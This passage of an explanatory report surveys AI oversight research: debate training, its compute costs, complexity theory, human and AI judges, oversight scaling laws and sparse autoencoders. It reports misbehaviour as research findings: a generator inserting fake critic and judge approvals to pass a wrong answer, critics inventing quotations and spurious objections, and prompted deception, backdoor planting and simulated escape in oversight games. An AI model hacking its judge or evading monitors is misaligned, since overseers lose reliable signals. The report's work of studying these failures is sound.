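For example, a transcript from late in a run without a critic includes a problem about a secretary typing nine letters. The letters arrive one at a time on top of a pile, the secretary types from the top, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 is always typed after lunch, before the other remaining letters. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it after typing some of the other remaining letters. The generator's solution also included remarks written as if by the critic and the judge, both finding the logic sound, and the judge accepted the solution. Over such runs, the judge's written evaluations shrank from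 about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In a debate run, by contrast, the generator minimized an expression by substituting a boundary value that no permitted numbers can reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution after a long check of its own.

Persuasive tricks also seem to transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the team trained on a fifth of the data, rewards from the answer checker rose much more on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller for rewards from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses across questions, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could make a model behave worse on many others.

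Simpler remedies didn't work. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

### A weaker judge and one more round

The gap in ability between a model and its judge may grow as models improve. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem alone. Runs without a critic did worst, runs with a critic did better, and runs where the generator could also reply to the critique did best. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with only a critique. The ordinary judge gained nothing from a reply, since its verdicts were already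 reliable.

This is encouraging for debate, because the extra round uses the strong model's abilities to make up for the judge's weaknesses. The transcripts are less encouraging. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and generators replied in capitals with their own accusations. Accuracy still improved, and nobody has fully explained why.

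The team also tried prompts that told the generator to give convincing wrong answers. After about 20% of the training steps, the generator was ignoring the instruction, and in each set-up it peaked at roughly the same level as with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to undo than behaviour learned in training.

### Critics that fool the judge

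Like the generator, the critic is rewarded for convincing the judge, so it faces the same pressure. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques kept getting longer, the judge gave weight to length, and the critic won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about the paper. A reward that is almost always close to zero gives the generator little information about which of its solutions are better.

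Part of the critic's advantage comes from moving second, because it can tailor its attack to the solution while the generator has to prepare for any attack. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this imbalance because it forces the generator to write solutions that withstand criticism. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of the facts, and they tolerate false critiques as long as the generator's solutions improve.

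Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced and gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critics were already more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Critics ended up behaving the same way whether the prompt told them to be honest brokers and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against the solutions. Under both prompts, they found real gaps in some solutions and quibbled over the wording of the problem in others.

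The word limit may also keep the judge from learning of an error that takes 300 words to explain. That is tolerable for school competition problems, but explaining a subtle flaw in a 50,000-line program could easily take more space than the limit allows. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and protocols, training by debate leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

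Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, which also used mathematics problems and a weaker judge. In that experiment the generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and did so more as training continued. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models' starting points. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions, so its trainers handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, whereas the DeepMind model still had a lot to learn in both roles. But the DeepMind critics also exploited the judge with spurious objections until the team limited their length, so the word limits may explain as much of the difference as the starting points do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*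 (2026) credits the DeepMind experiment with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but still counts exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

Another result suggests that the judge limits how well a critic learns, even when the model can tell right solutions from wrong ones. The team trained critics on fixed solutions with the correct answers available. Critics that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do it reasonably well, but those that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or because it rarely changed its mind.

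### What debate adds to the cost of training

Kenton and colleagues report that debate took more training steps to reach its peak. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles stable. Half of each batch went to the critic. They also report that sharing one network between the roles saves memory but may cause them to interfere with each other, and that debate makes the software more complex and the training harder to get right, which takes engineers' time.

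A token budget shows how these costs combine. The unit below is the compute for the model in training to write one token. The figures rest on assumptions chosen for illustration, not on measurements from the experiment:

- a solution takes 8,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are visible, and a critique takes 4,000, nearly all of them private reasoning;
- each of the eight votes takes 4,000 tokens, which is about 3,000 words, and the judge has a quarter of the parameters, so a vote costs 1,000 units;
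- updating the model on a token costs three times as much as writing it;
- when the critique is the turn in training, eight critiques share one solution;
- the cost of reading the other side's text is small enough to leave out.

| | No critic | Debate, training a solution | Debate, training a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the solution | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Writing the critique | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
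| Eight votes | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Updating the model | 24,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 44,000 | 25,000 |

Debate trains on about one critique per solution, so it uses 69,000 units per solution instead of 40,000, or 1.7 times as many. Of the extra 29,000 units, 4,000 are used to attack the solution during training and 25,000 to make the critic better at attacking.

The slower learning could matter more. If progress were proportional both to the learning rate and to the share of the batch that trains solutions, the generator would need eight times as many steps. Debate samples take slightly less compute on average, so training would take 6.9 times as much compute as it would without a critic. Learning doesn't usually slow down in exact proportion to the learning rate, so this estimate is pessimistic.

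All of this belongs to the fixed cost, *F*. If training against an AI judge took 10% of a model's training compute, debate would add about 7% to the total in the first case and 59% in the second. These percentages needn't rise as models grow, because if the judge grows in step with the model, the compute for writing, updating and judging rises together. They would rise if developers gave this kind of training a larger share of the compute, or if a widening gap between model and judge required more rounds. If the generator wrote a 4,000-token reply, trained like the other turns, each solution would take about 2.6 times as much compute as in training without a critic, before counting any slowdown.

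Most of the extra cost per solution depends on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary DeepMind runs, fixed critics gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic and the model that writes solutions must be trained together. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found no such need in a cheaper imitation of debate training. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then selected the texts that a weaker judge scored highest for the side that wrote them, instead of updating a model. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on coding problems. Adding a critic removed that effect, but choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference compared with choosing them at random.

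If a fixed critic is good enough, the 25,000 units for training critiques disappear, and debate costs about 10% more per solution instead of 70%. The evidence that a fixed critic is good enough is still weak. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, at about $500 each for the debaters' text. The debaters had no private reasoning, and selecting among finished texts can't show whether a trick learned on one question carries over to others. Arcadia Alignment also says that trained critics may matter only under the stronger optimization of full training. Developers might be able to compromise by training the critic early and then freezing it. In the DeepMind runs, matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggested that the critic stopped improving after about 25% of the run and the generator after about 40%. Kenton and colleagues didn't report a test of freezing the critic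 early.

### Debate on every answer

In the DeepMind design, the finished model answers as the generator does in its first turn, and Kenton and colleagues discard the rest of the debate. The per-use cost *v* and the added delay are therefore both zero, as with elicitation.

A company could also run a debate on each answer and withhold those that the judge rejects. On the assumptions above, a critique and a single vote would add 5,000 units to an answer that takes 8,000, an overhead of 63%. With eight votes, the overhead would be 150%. The user would also wait longer, since the critic needs the complete solution before it can start and the judge needs the complete critique. If all three wrote at the same speed, the wait would double.

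Without debate training, whether debating each answer helps depends on the models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer argues for it unopposed. They measured macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models, although one of those gains halved when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt. Debate had no detectable effect for the other two pairs.

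Debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In one of the failed pairs, reviewers found that the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. Because of the first condition, debate helps less when the judge is better. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in one successful pair with a model as large as the critic, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge did better without help.

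They also found that the first critique accounted for the whole gain. In the successful pairs, verdicts with and without the later replies agreed 94–99% of the time, so a company that runs a debate on every answer could stop after one critique. In the DeepMind experiment with the weakened judge, replies did help during training. The two results are compatible, because a reply that seldom changes a verdict may still affect what the generator learns over thousands of steps.

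A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics, where the results are weaker than the comparison with consultancy suggests. Consultancy tends to persuade the judge to agree, so a judge that sees only the answer is a stricter baseline. It is also closer to the DeepMind runs without a critic. Compared with that baseline, a single critique raised macro-F1 from 0.641 to 0.709 for the strongest of three pairs, left it at 0.625 for the weakest, and lowered it from 0.750 to 0.727 for the third.

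The update also reports that judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. In one pair, the share of cases they identified correctly fell from 0.875 to 0.466. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from judges deferring to a critic that is usually right. Commenting on the update, the debate researcher Julian Michael objected that the set-up isn't really adversarial, because the critic may agree with the answer, and that it amounts to a grader with extra scaffolding. The scheme relies on the critic's honesty, which is a serious problem for overseeing a model that might mislead its supervisors but hardly matters to a company that only wants better verdicts from honest models.

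Developers can also combine debate training with per-answer debate. Kenton and colleagues note that debate yields an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and two copies of an already misaligned model could collude to fool the judge. They suggest training models by debate first, while the models are still unlikely to collude, and then running the full debate on some answers after release. Checking one answer in 100 would cut the 63% overhead to 0.6%, but the other 99 would go out unchecked.

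### Beyond competition mathematics

The team could check the judge's verdicts on mathematics problems, but debate is meant for tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research or judging whether code is easy to maintain. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble with these tasks, since a plausible argument is harder to tell from a sound one when no calculation can check it. The critic's tricks might then persuade the judge more often than its real objections do.

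Testing debate on mathematics may have made it look worse than it is in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. Even after the critic exposed an error, the judge might therefore have had to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Scoring the final answer also means the experiment can't show whether debate improved the reasoning as well as the results.

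The compute estimate also depends on the task. Solutions to competition problems are short, so the compute needed to read them could be left out of the estimate. Kenton and colleagues note that a single attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens. A judge that read all of that even once would use far more compute on reading than on its verdict. Debate could reduce the reading if the critic directed the judge to the few disputed passages, but the DeepMind judge always saw the whole solution. If the judges were people, collecting eight votes on every training sample would be impractical, so the amount of judging a debate needs would have to be counted separately.

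The judge and the model in training also had similar designs and training data. A human judge facing a far more capable model could make different kinds of errors. The experiment is closer to real use if developers do use each model to grade its successor. For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues propose training a small model with a small judge and using a much stronger model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the correct answers.

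## How much judging a debate needs

The main saving debate promises is human time. The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues limits the judge to polynomial time, so the judge's work can grow as a fixed power of the question's length. This is a loose limit for a person. If the work grows with the square of the length, a question ten times as long takes a hundred times as much judging. Later theory has cut the judge's share to a few dozen bits, but mostly by giving the debaters more to do, and experiments with real judges have hardly tested this reduction.

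### Forty-three bits for a trillion steps

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The count includes bits of both the question and the transcript, and the judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous one. It excludes the length of the transcript, most of which may go unread.

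The counts are low because of a technique called cross-examination. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a long calculation. Alice says it is 0, and Bob says it is 1. The calculation is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Everyone, including the judge, knows how the gates connect.

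1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice's own record ends in 1, he can point to the final gate instead.
3. The judge reads Bob's number and looks up that gate's output and two inputs.
4. If the gate is an AND with inputs 1 and 1, and Alice has written 0, Bob wins. If the gate is correct, Alice wins.

When Alice is wrong about the result, she can't write a record without a fault, because a record in which every gate follows from its inputs is simply the correct calculation. When she is right, Bob has no fault to point to. For a circuit with *s* gates, Bob's number takes log₂(*s*) bits and the check takes three more:

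bits read ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

For a trillion gates, log₂(*s*) is about 39.9, which rounds up to 40, so the judge reads 43 bits. That is about as much information as nine random letters. Making the calculation a thousand times longer adds only ten bits.

The paper's main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. Alice writes out the judge's work, Bob points to a fault in it, and the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate around 20 queries for a question of a million bits, whatever its difficulty. But 20 is the minimum for any question of that length whose answer can depend on every bit, since a judge who reads fewer can't take account of a million different positions. The upper limit depends on how much work the judge would otherwise have done. If that work grows with the square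 of the question's length, it comes to a trillion steps, and the limit is again 43 bits.

Alice still has to write a trillion values. This is easy for an ordinary computer program, because the processor produces the values anyway, but a language model uses compute for every token it writes. If each value took one token, Gemma 3 27B would need about 5.4 × 10²² operations for a single debate, about 2% of the compute used to train it. Bob may have to redo the whole calculation to find the fault. Cross-examination therefore shifts work from people to computers. That is often worthwhile, but debating every answer this way would raise a company's per-use cost *v*.

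Another protocol in the same paper needs a much shorter transcript for some calculations. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns pointing to the input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the question that the judge can look up. The transcript contains one bit for each layer of the circuit. If a trillion gates fit into 40 layers, the judge reads 40 bits of transcript and one bit of the question. Nobody writes out a trillion values, although the debaters still have to work out which input to point to. For a chain a billion layers deep, the judge has to read a billion bits.

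All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies fixed rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models scale the same way and how the count changes when a step requires human judgement.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), dealt with the debaters' computing power. In the original framework, the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real model can do. With the paper's protocols, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win a dispute about a calculation of *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited time. For a trillion steps, that is about 40 times the work of the calculation itself, before any constant factors. The judge consults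 people a fixed number of times, however large *T* is. Each consultation is a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear, so these counts aren't comparable with counts of bits.

The protocol assumes that the debater can write out a complete argument and that people, given enough time, could check all of it. The debaters must also predict accurately what people would say about each step, because only the judge consults real people, and only during training. Once the model is in use, the debate still runs, but the user trusts the answer as long as the opponent raises no objection, so each use requires only compute.

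Since people don't always agree, a second version of the protocol treats human judgement as a probability. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes a study because 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters and compares the result with Alice's figure. The number of judgements grows with *K*², where *K* measures how much small changes in these probabilities affect the final answer. If *K* stays the same, the number doesn't grow with *T*, but it can still be enormous. With *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million human judgements for one dispute. Constants in proofs are often larger than necessary, and the version that the researchers checked in the proof language Lean uses different ones. Even so, by ordinary statistics it takes about 70 raters to confirm a figure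 of 75% to within ten percentage points.

When debaters split a claim repeatedly, as in the debate about counting primes, they need to write out only the part in dispute. The drawback is the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose that *x* is the product of two huge primes and Alice claims that *x* is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that *x* isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false. To identify which one, he would have to find a factor, and there is no known efficient method for that, so he loses even though he is right. Similar arguments came up unplanned in early debate experiments.

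In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob has the easier job of estimating how probable each of Alice's subclaims is. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last and smallest one. If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among a hundred and neither debater can find it, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks, his estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

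This protection limits the arguments an honest debater can use. Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts, so the protocol accepts only stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. A number *ρ* measures this sensitivity. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ*% chance of changing. (In July 2026 the researchers corrected this definition, which had caused an error in their main theorem.) An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she raises.

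Bob's computing effort is modest only if Alice splits each claim into very few subclaims, because it includes a factor of *q* × 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims, about 160,000 for five and more than ten billion for ten.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove that factor in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their version, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a random subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support a method, and counts 66 in favour. If most of the 99 don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so a random pick has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake. Here *ρ* is about 4. If she counts only 50 in favour, one mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob can show that her argument is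 too sensitive.

Three rounds of such splits produce 970,299 claims at the bottom. A single run of the protocol has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance. Honesty is also the best strategy for both debaters on each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can access human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Their count includes verdicts that Bob predicts for himself, so people might not have to make all 190.

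The saving disappears when every part of an argument must hold. The claim that a 50,000-line program has no flaws is false if any line has one, so *ρ* equals the number of subclaims and random sampling is no better than reading everything. The same is true of a typical mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the programmer could supply many overlapping tests, so the case for the program doesn't depend on any single one. That makes sense for accidental bugs, but someone who hides a backdoor will make sure it passes the expected tests.

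The second debater may also be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single model has to convince the judge, with limited computation on both sides. Li and colleagues describe one such construction, which works if the result still holds when a few judgements are wrong, or if the judgements follow a particular algebraic structure, which human judgements are unlikely to do.

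### People and AI models as judges

The most detailed recent evidence on human judges shows how well people judge short debates, though it doesn't test these protocols. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported 507 judgements by online participants across five conditions. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each participant chose a statement, read an argument about it and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In consultancy, one copy argued for one statement and the participant could ask it questions.

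Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 judges. Consultancy left accuracy almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but participants' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. People who were confidently misled would give a developer worse training data than people who knew they were unsure.

The gain from debate is real but less impressive than it looks. The group started below chance, at 41%, and its final score of 53 correct answers out of 92 is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Guessing again would have moved the score towards 50% anyway. But guessing would have changed right answers as readily as wrong ones, whereas 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it and only 4 of the 38 who began with the right one abandoned it.

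A complete debate of 600 words takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At the average pay for debate judges in the study, £16.93 an hour, that costs about 70 pence, not counting the time needed to answer the questions. Better verdicts cost more:

- When the researchers combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose to 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. This triples the human work.
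- Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% in a pooled sample. Only 27.6% of the verdicts passed, so each usable one costs 3.6 times as much.
- Letting participants discuss the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes added nothing. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

AI judges gave more than 75,000 verdicts in the same project. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People gained more from debate than most of these models did, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were still far more accurate than people at the end, probably because they already knew many of the facts. A developer who only wanted correct verdicts on these questions would have had no reason to pay people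 to judge.

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why people gained more, and it favours human judges for questions beyond the judging model's knowledge. But the researchers wrote the study's simple factual claims themselves and did not have experts verify them. The judges compared two competing accounts and never had to check one step of a long argument, so the results provide little evidence about whether cross-examination would work with people.

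### Wider gaps and longer chains

If the model under oversight keeps improving and the judge doesn't, the judge's verdicts should get worse. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly this happens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent: debate, the party game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. They rated the models with Elo scores, which are also used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

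In the main debate test, which used questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with higher general ratings did better. The debaters' scores stayed flat because one debater's gain is the other's loss. This is encouraging because it suggests that more persuasive debaters won't necessarily overwhelm the judge. The results on code were less favourable, as general ability helped the models that planted backdoors more than the ones that looked for them. The stronger attackers produced working code more often, but they didn't hide their backdoors better.

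Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of successful oversight when the overseer starts 400 points behind in general ability. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The figures come from lines fitted to the game results, and they generally fall further for larger gaps.

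These percentages already allow for intermediate overseers. A weak trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, up to the model that matters. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. In the simplest version of the model, ability in the game rises one point for every point of general ability, and the result depends on whether the overseer has an advantage over an equally able opponent. For a total gap of 800 points, the formula of Engels and colleagues gives these chances:

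| Steps of oversight | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | No advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27.0% | 0.03% |

Extra overseers therefore help only when the game already favours oversight, and even then only up to a point. Each one must also be trained and checked, which adds to the fixed cost *F*. In the backdoor game, Engels and colleagues found that two steps worked best for a middle range of gaps, and a single step was better beyond that range.

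These are rough estimates. The researchers prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, and people's ratings of chatbots are an imperfect measure of ability. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in an early overseer could easily carry over to later ones.

### From bits to hours

A developer pays for hours of work, and the hours depend on more than the number of bits:

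hours = debates judged × judgements per debate × people per judgement × time per judgement

Suppose a developer has three people judge each of 10,000 training debates. At two and a half minutes per judgement, this takes 1,250 hours and costs about £21,000 at the rate paid in the October study. If each judgement instead takes a specialist an hour at £100, the total is 30,000 hours and £3 million. The theory can keep the number of judgements per debate small, but it doesn't limit how long each one takes.

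Some disputes can be settled with a quick check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large code change that narrows to one function, then to one call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is running. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. A debate about a contract might narrow to a single comma. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, and deciding what one means may take a lawyer.

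Understanding the context also adds to the judge's work. The judge in the circuit model knows every connection in advance, so three bits are enough to check a gate. A judge who sees only one line of a long program needs to know what the variables stand for and what the surrounding code is meant to do. The debaters can explain this, but then the judge has to trust the explanation or let them debate it as well.

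One wrong verdict from a judge can lead a model to make many mistakes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how a model learns from a series of verdicts without ever seeing the correct answers. They construct problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labels, *k* wrong labels add only slightly more than *k* mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't save money by hiring careless judges. Asking several people to judge helps if their errors are independent, but does little if they share a misconception.

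For some questions there may be no step to check. Lechner and colleagues argue that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world. A model might recognize a disease from a faint pattern learned from millions of scans, without any chain of reasoning from image to diagnosis. However long two debaters argued about the scan, a doctor couldn't verify the pattern by looking at one part of it. The doctor could check how often the model had been right about earlier patients, but that requires correct diagnoses for those patients, the same kind of validation data that elicitation needs.

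## Sparse autoencoders for the Gemma models

Debate gives a judge little to check when a model recognizes something from a learned pattern instead of reasoning step by step. The pattern must still leave traces in the model's activations, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to catalogue such traces without knowing in advance what they are. Google DeepMind has trained two public suites of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models, which show how much compute it takes to map a model's internals in detail. Training a single autoencoder takes little compute, but covering every layer takes far more. On most practical tasks tested so far, simpler methods have done as well or better.

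### From an activation to a few features

Reading activations directly rarely works, because a single number in an activation usually responds to many unrelated things. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) starts from the observation that a model may be able to detect millions of concepts but uses only a few at a time. It uses the concept of relativity when the text is about Einstein and the concept of eggs when the text is about omelettes, but seldom both at once. An activation might therefore be a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call this set a dictionary and its entries features. A sparse autoencoder is trained to learn the dictionary.

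For an activation *x*, the calculation has two steps:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

In the first step, the encoder *E* gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and σ sets a score to zero if it is below that feature's threshold. In the second, the decoder *D* rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary entries of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, the thresholds and the constants *a* and *b*. Suppose three features score 4.0, 0.6 and 2.5, and each has a threshold of 1. Then σ sets the 0.6 to zero, and the rebuilt activation *x̂* is 4.0 times the first entry plus 2.5 times the third, plus *b*.

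Training minimizes

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. Without the second term, the network could use thousands of features for every token, and no single feature would need to mean anything. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues changed the second term to penalize the squared difference between the number of active features per token and a target, such as 10 or 100.

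A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents by reading passages that activate it. For example, one Gemma feature activates on "hot cakes" and on "cats and dogs" in a sentence about rain, and seems to represent idioms.

### Transcoders and the cost of connecting layers

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. Each layer of a Gemma model includes an MLP, a block that processes each token's activations separately. A transcoder uses a dictionary of features to predict the MLP's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer lead to features in another. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the simple part of the computation doesn't need dictionary features.

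Models can also spread one concept across several layers, so separate dictionaries for each layer would record it several times. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and every later one.

Cross-layer transcoders are difficult because they have so many connections. In a model with 62 layers, separate transcoders need 62 sets of decoder weights. A cross-layer transcoder needs one set for each pairing of a layer it reads from with a layer it writes to, or 62 × 63 / 2 = 1,953 sets. With a fixed number of features per layer, doubling the layers roughly quadruples the weights and the arithmetic.

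Most of that arithmetic is wasted because, if 150 of 262,144 features are active, more than 99.9% of the decoder's multiplications are by zero. A sparse kernel, which is a low-level routine, avoids this by fetching only the dictionary entries of the active features and adding them up. With this kernel, the work grows in proportion to the number of layers if the total number of active features stays fixed. The weights still take up memory, so McDougall and colleagues split them across many chips. They also started the multi-layer training from finished single-layer dictionaries to save time.

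McDougall and colleagues used sparse kernels with a design that fixes the number of active features in each batch. The sparse autoencoders they released use learned thresholds instead, and at their scale they saw no benefit in extending the kernels to the learned-threshold design. They trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained crosscoders on four layers.

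### What the two suites cost

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | All layers of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The 2024 suite took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind. That comparison excludes the compute used for the larger model whose outputs Gemma 2 9B was partly trained to imitate. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the suite took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. The suite also covers the 2B model and part of the 27B, so it took less than 15% as much compute as training the whole family.

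For the later suite, McDougall and colleagues stored about five times as much data. The suite has a trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the five Gemma 3 models combined. Its design allows a rough estimate of the compute used for Gemma 3 27B. A dictionary of 262,144 features on activations 5,376 numbers wide has about 2.8 billion parameters. Training it takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token and the 8 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for dictionaries of this size. The suite has two such dictionaries, with different sparsity, at each of three sites in all 62 layers. Training all 372 takes about 5 × 10²² operations, or 2% of the compute for training the model. Transcoders of the same size bring the total to between 3% and 4%.

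Storage is such a large item because producing activations takes more compute than learning from them. Running Gemma 3 27B over 8 billion tokens takes 4.3 × 10²⁰ operations, about three times as many as training one of these dictionaries on those activations. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to retrain their dictionaries with different settings, and calculated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Disk speed then became a bottleneck. A single training run on Gemma 2 9B had to read more than a gibibyte per second, so the team built servers that fed one stream of activations to several runs.

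All of this is part of the fixed cost, *F*. Whether *F* grows faster than the cost of training the model depends on how many features people want. If the number of features per site stays fixed, the cost of the dictionaries falls relative to the cost of training the model as the model gets wider, just as it does for probes. But larger models probably represent more concepts, and Google DeepMind thinks a language model may be able to detect billions of them.

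Developers don't have to train dictionaries from scratch for every version of a model. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on its chat version as dictionaries trained on the chat version. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their base dictionaries for the chat models instead of training new ones.

The delay was longer for the second suite. Gemma 3's technical report came out in March 2025, and Gemma Scope 2 followed in December. Autoencoders that arrive nine months after a model can't inform the decision to release it, but a company could start training them on its own model before release and would have more reason to hurry.

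### Reading one token

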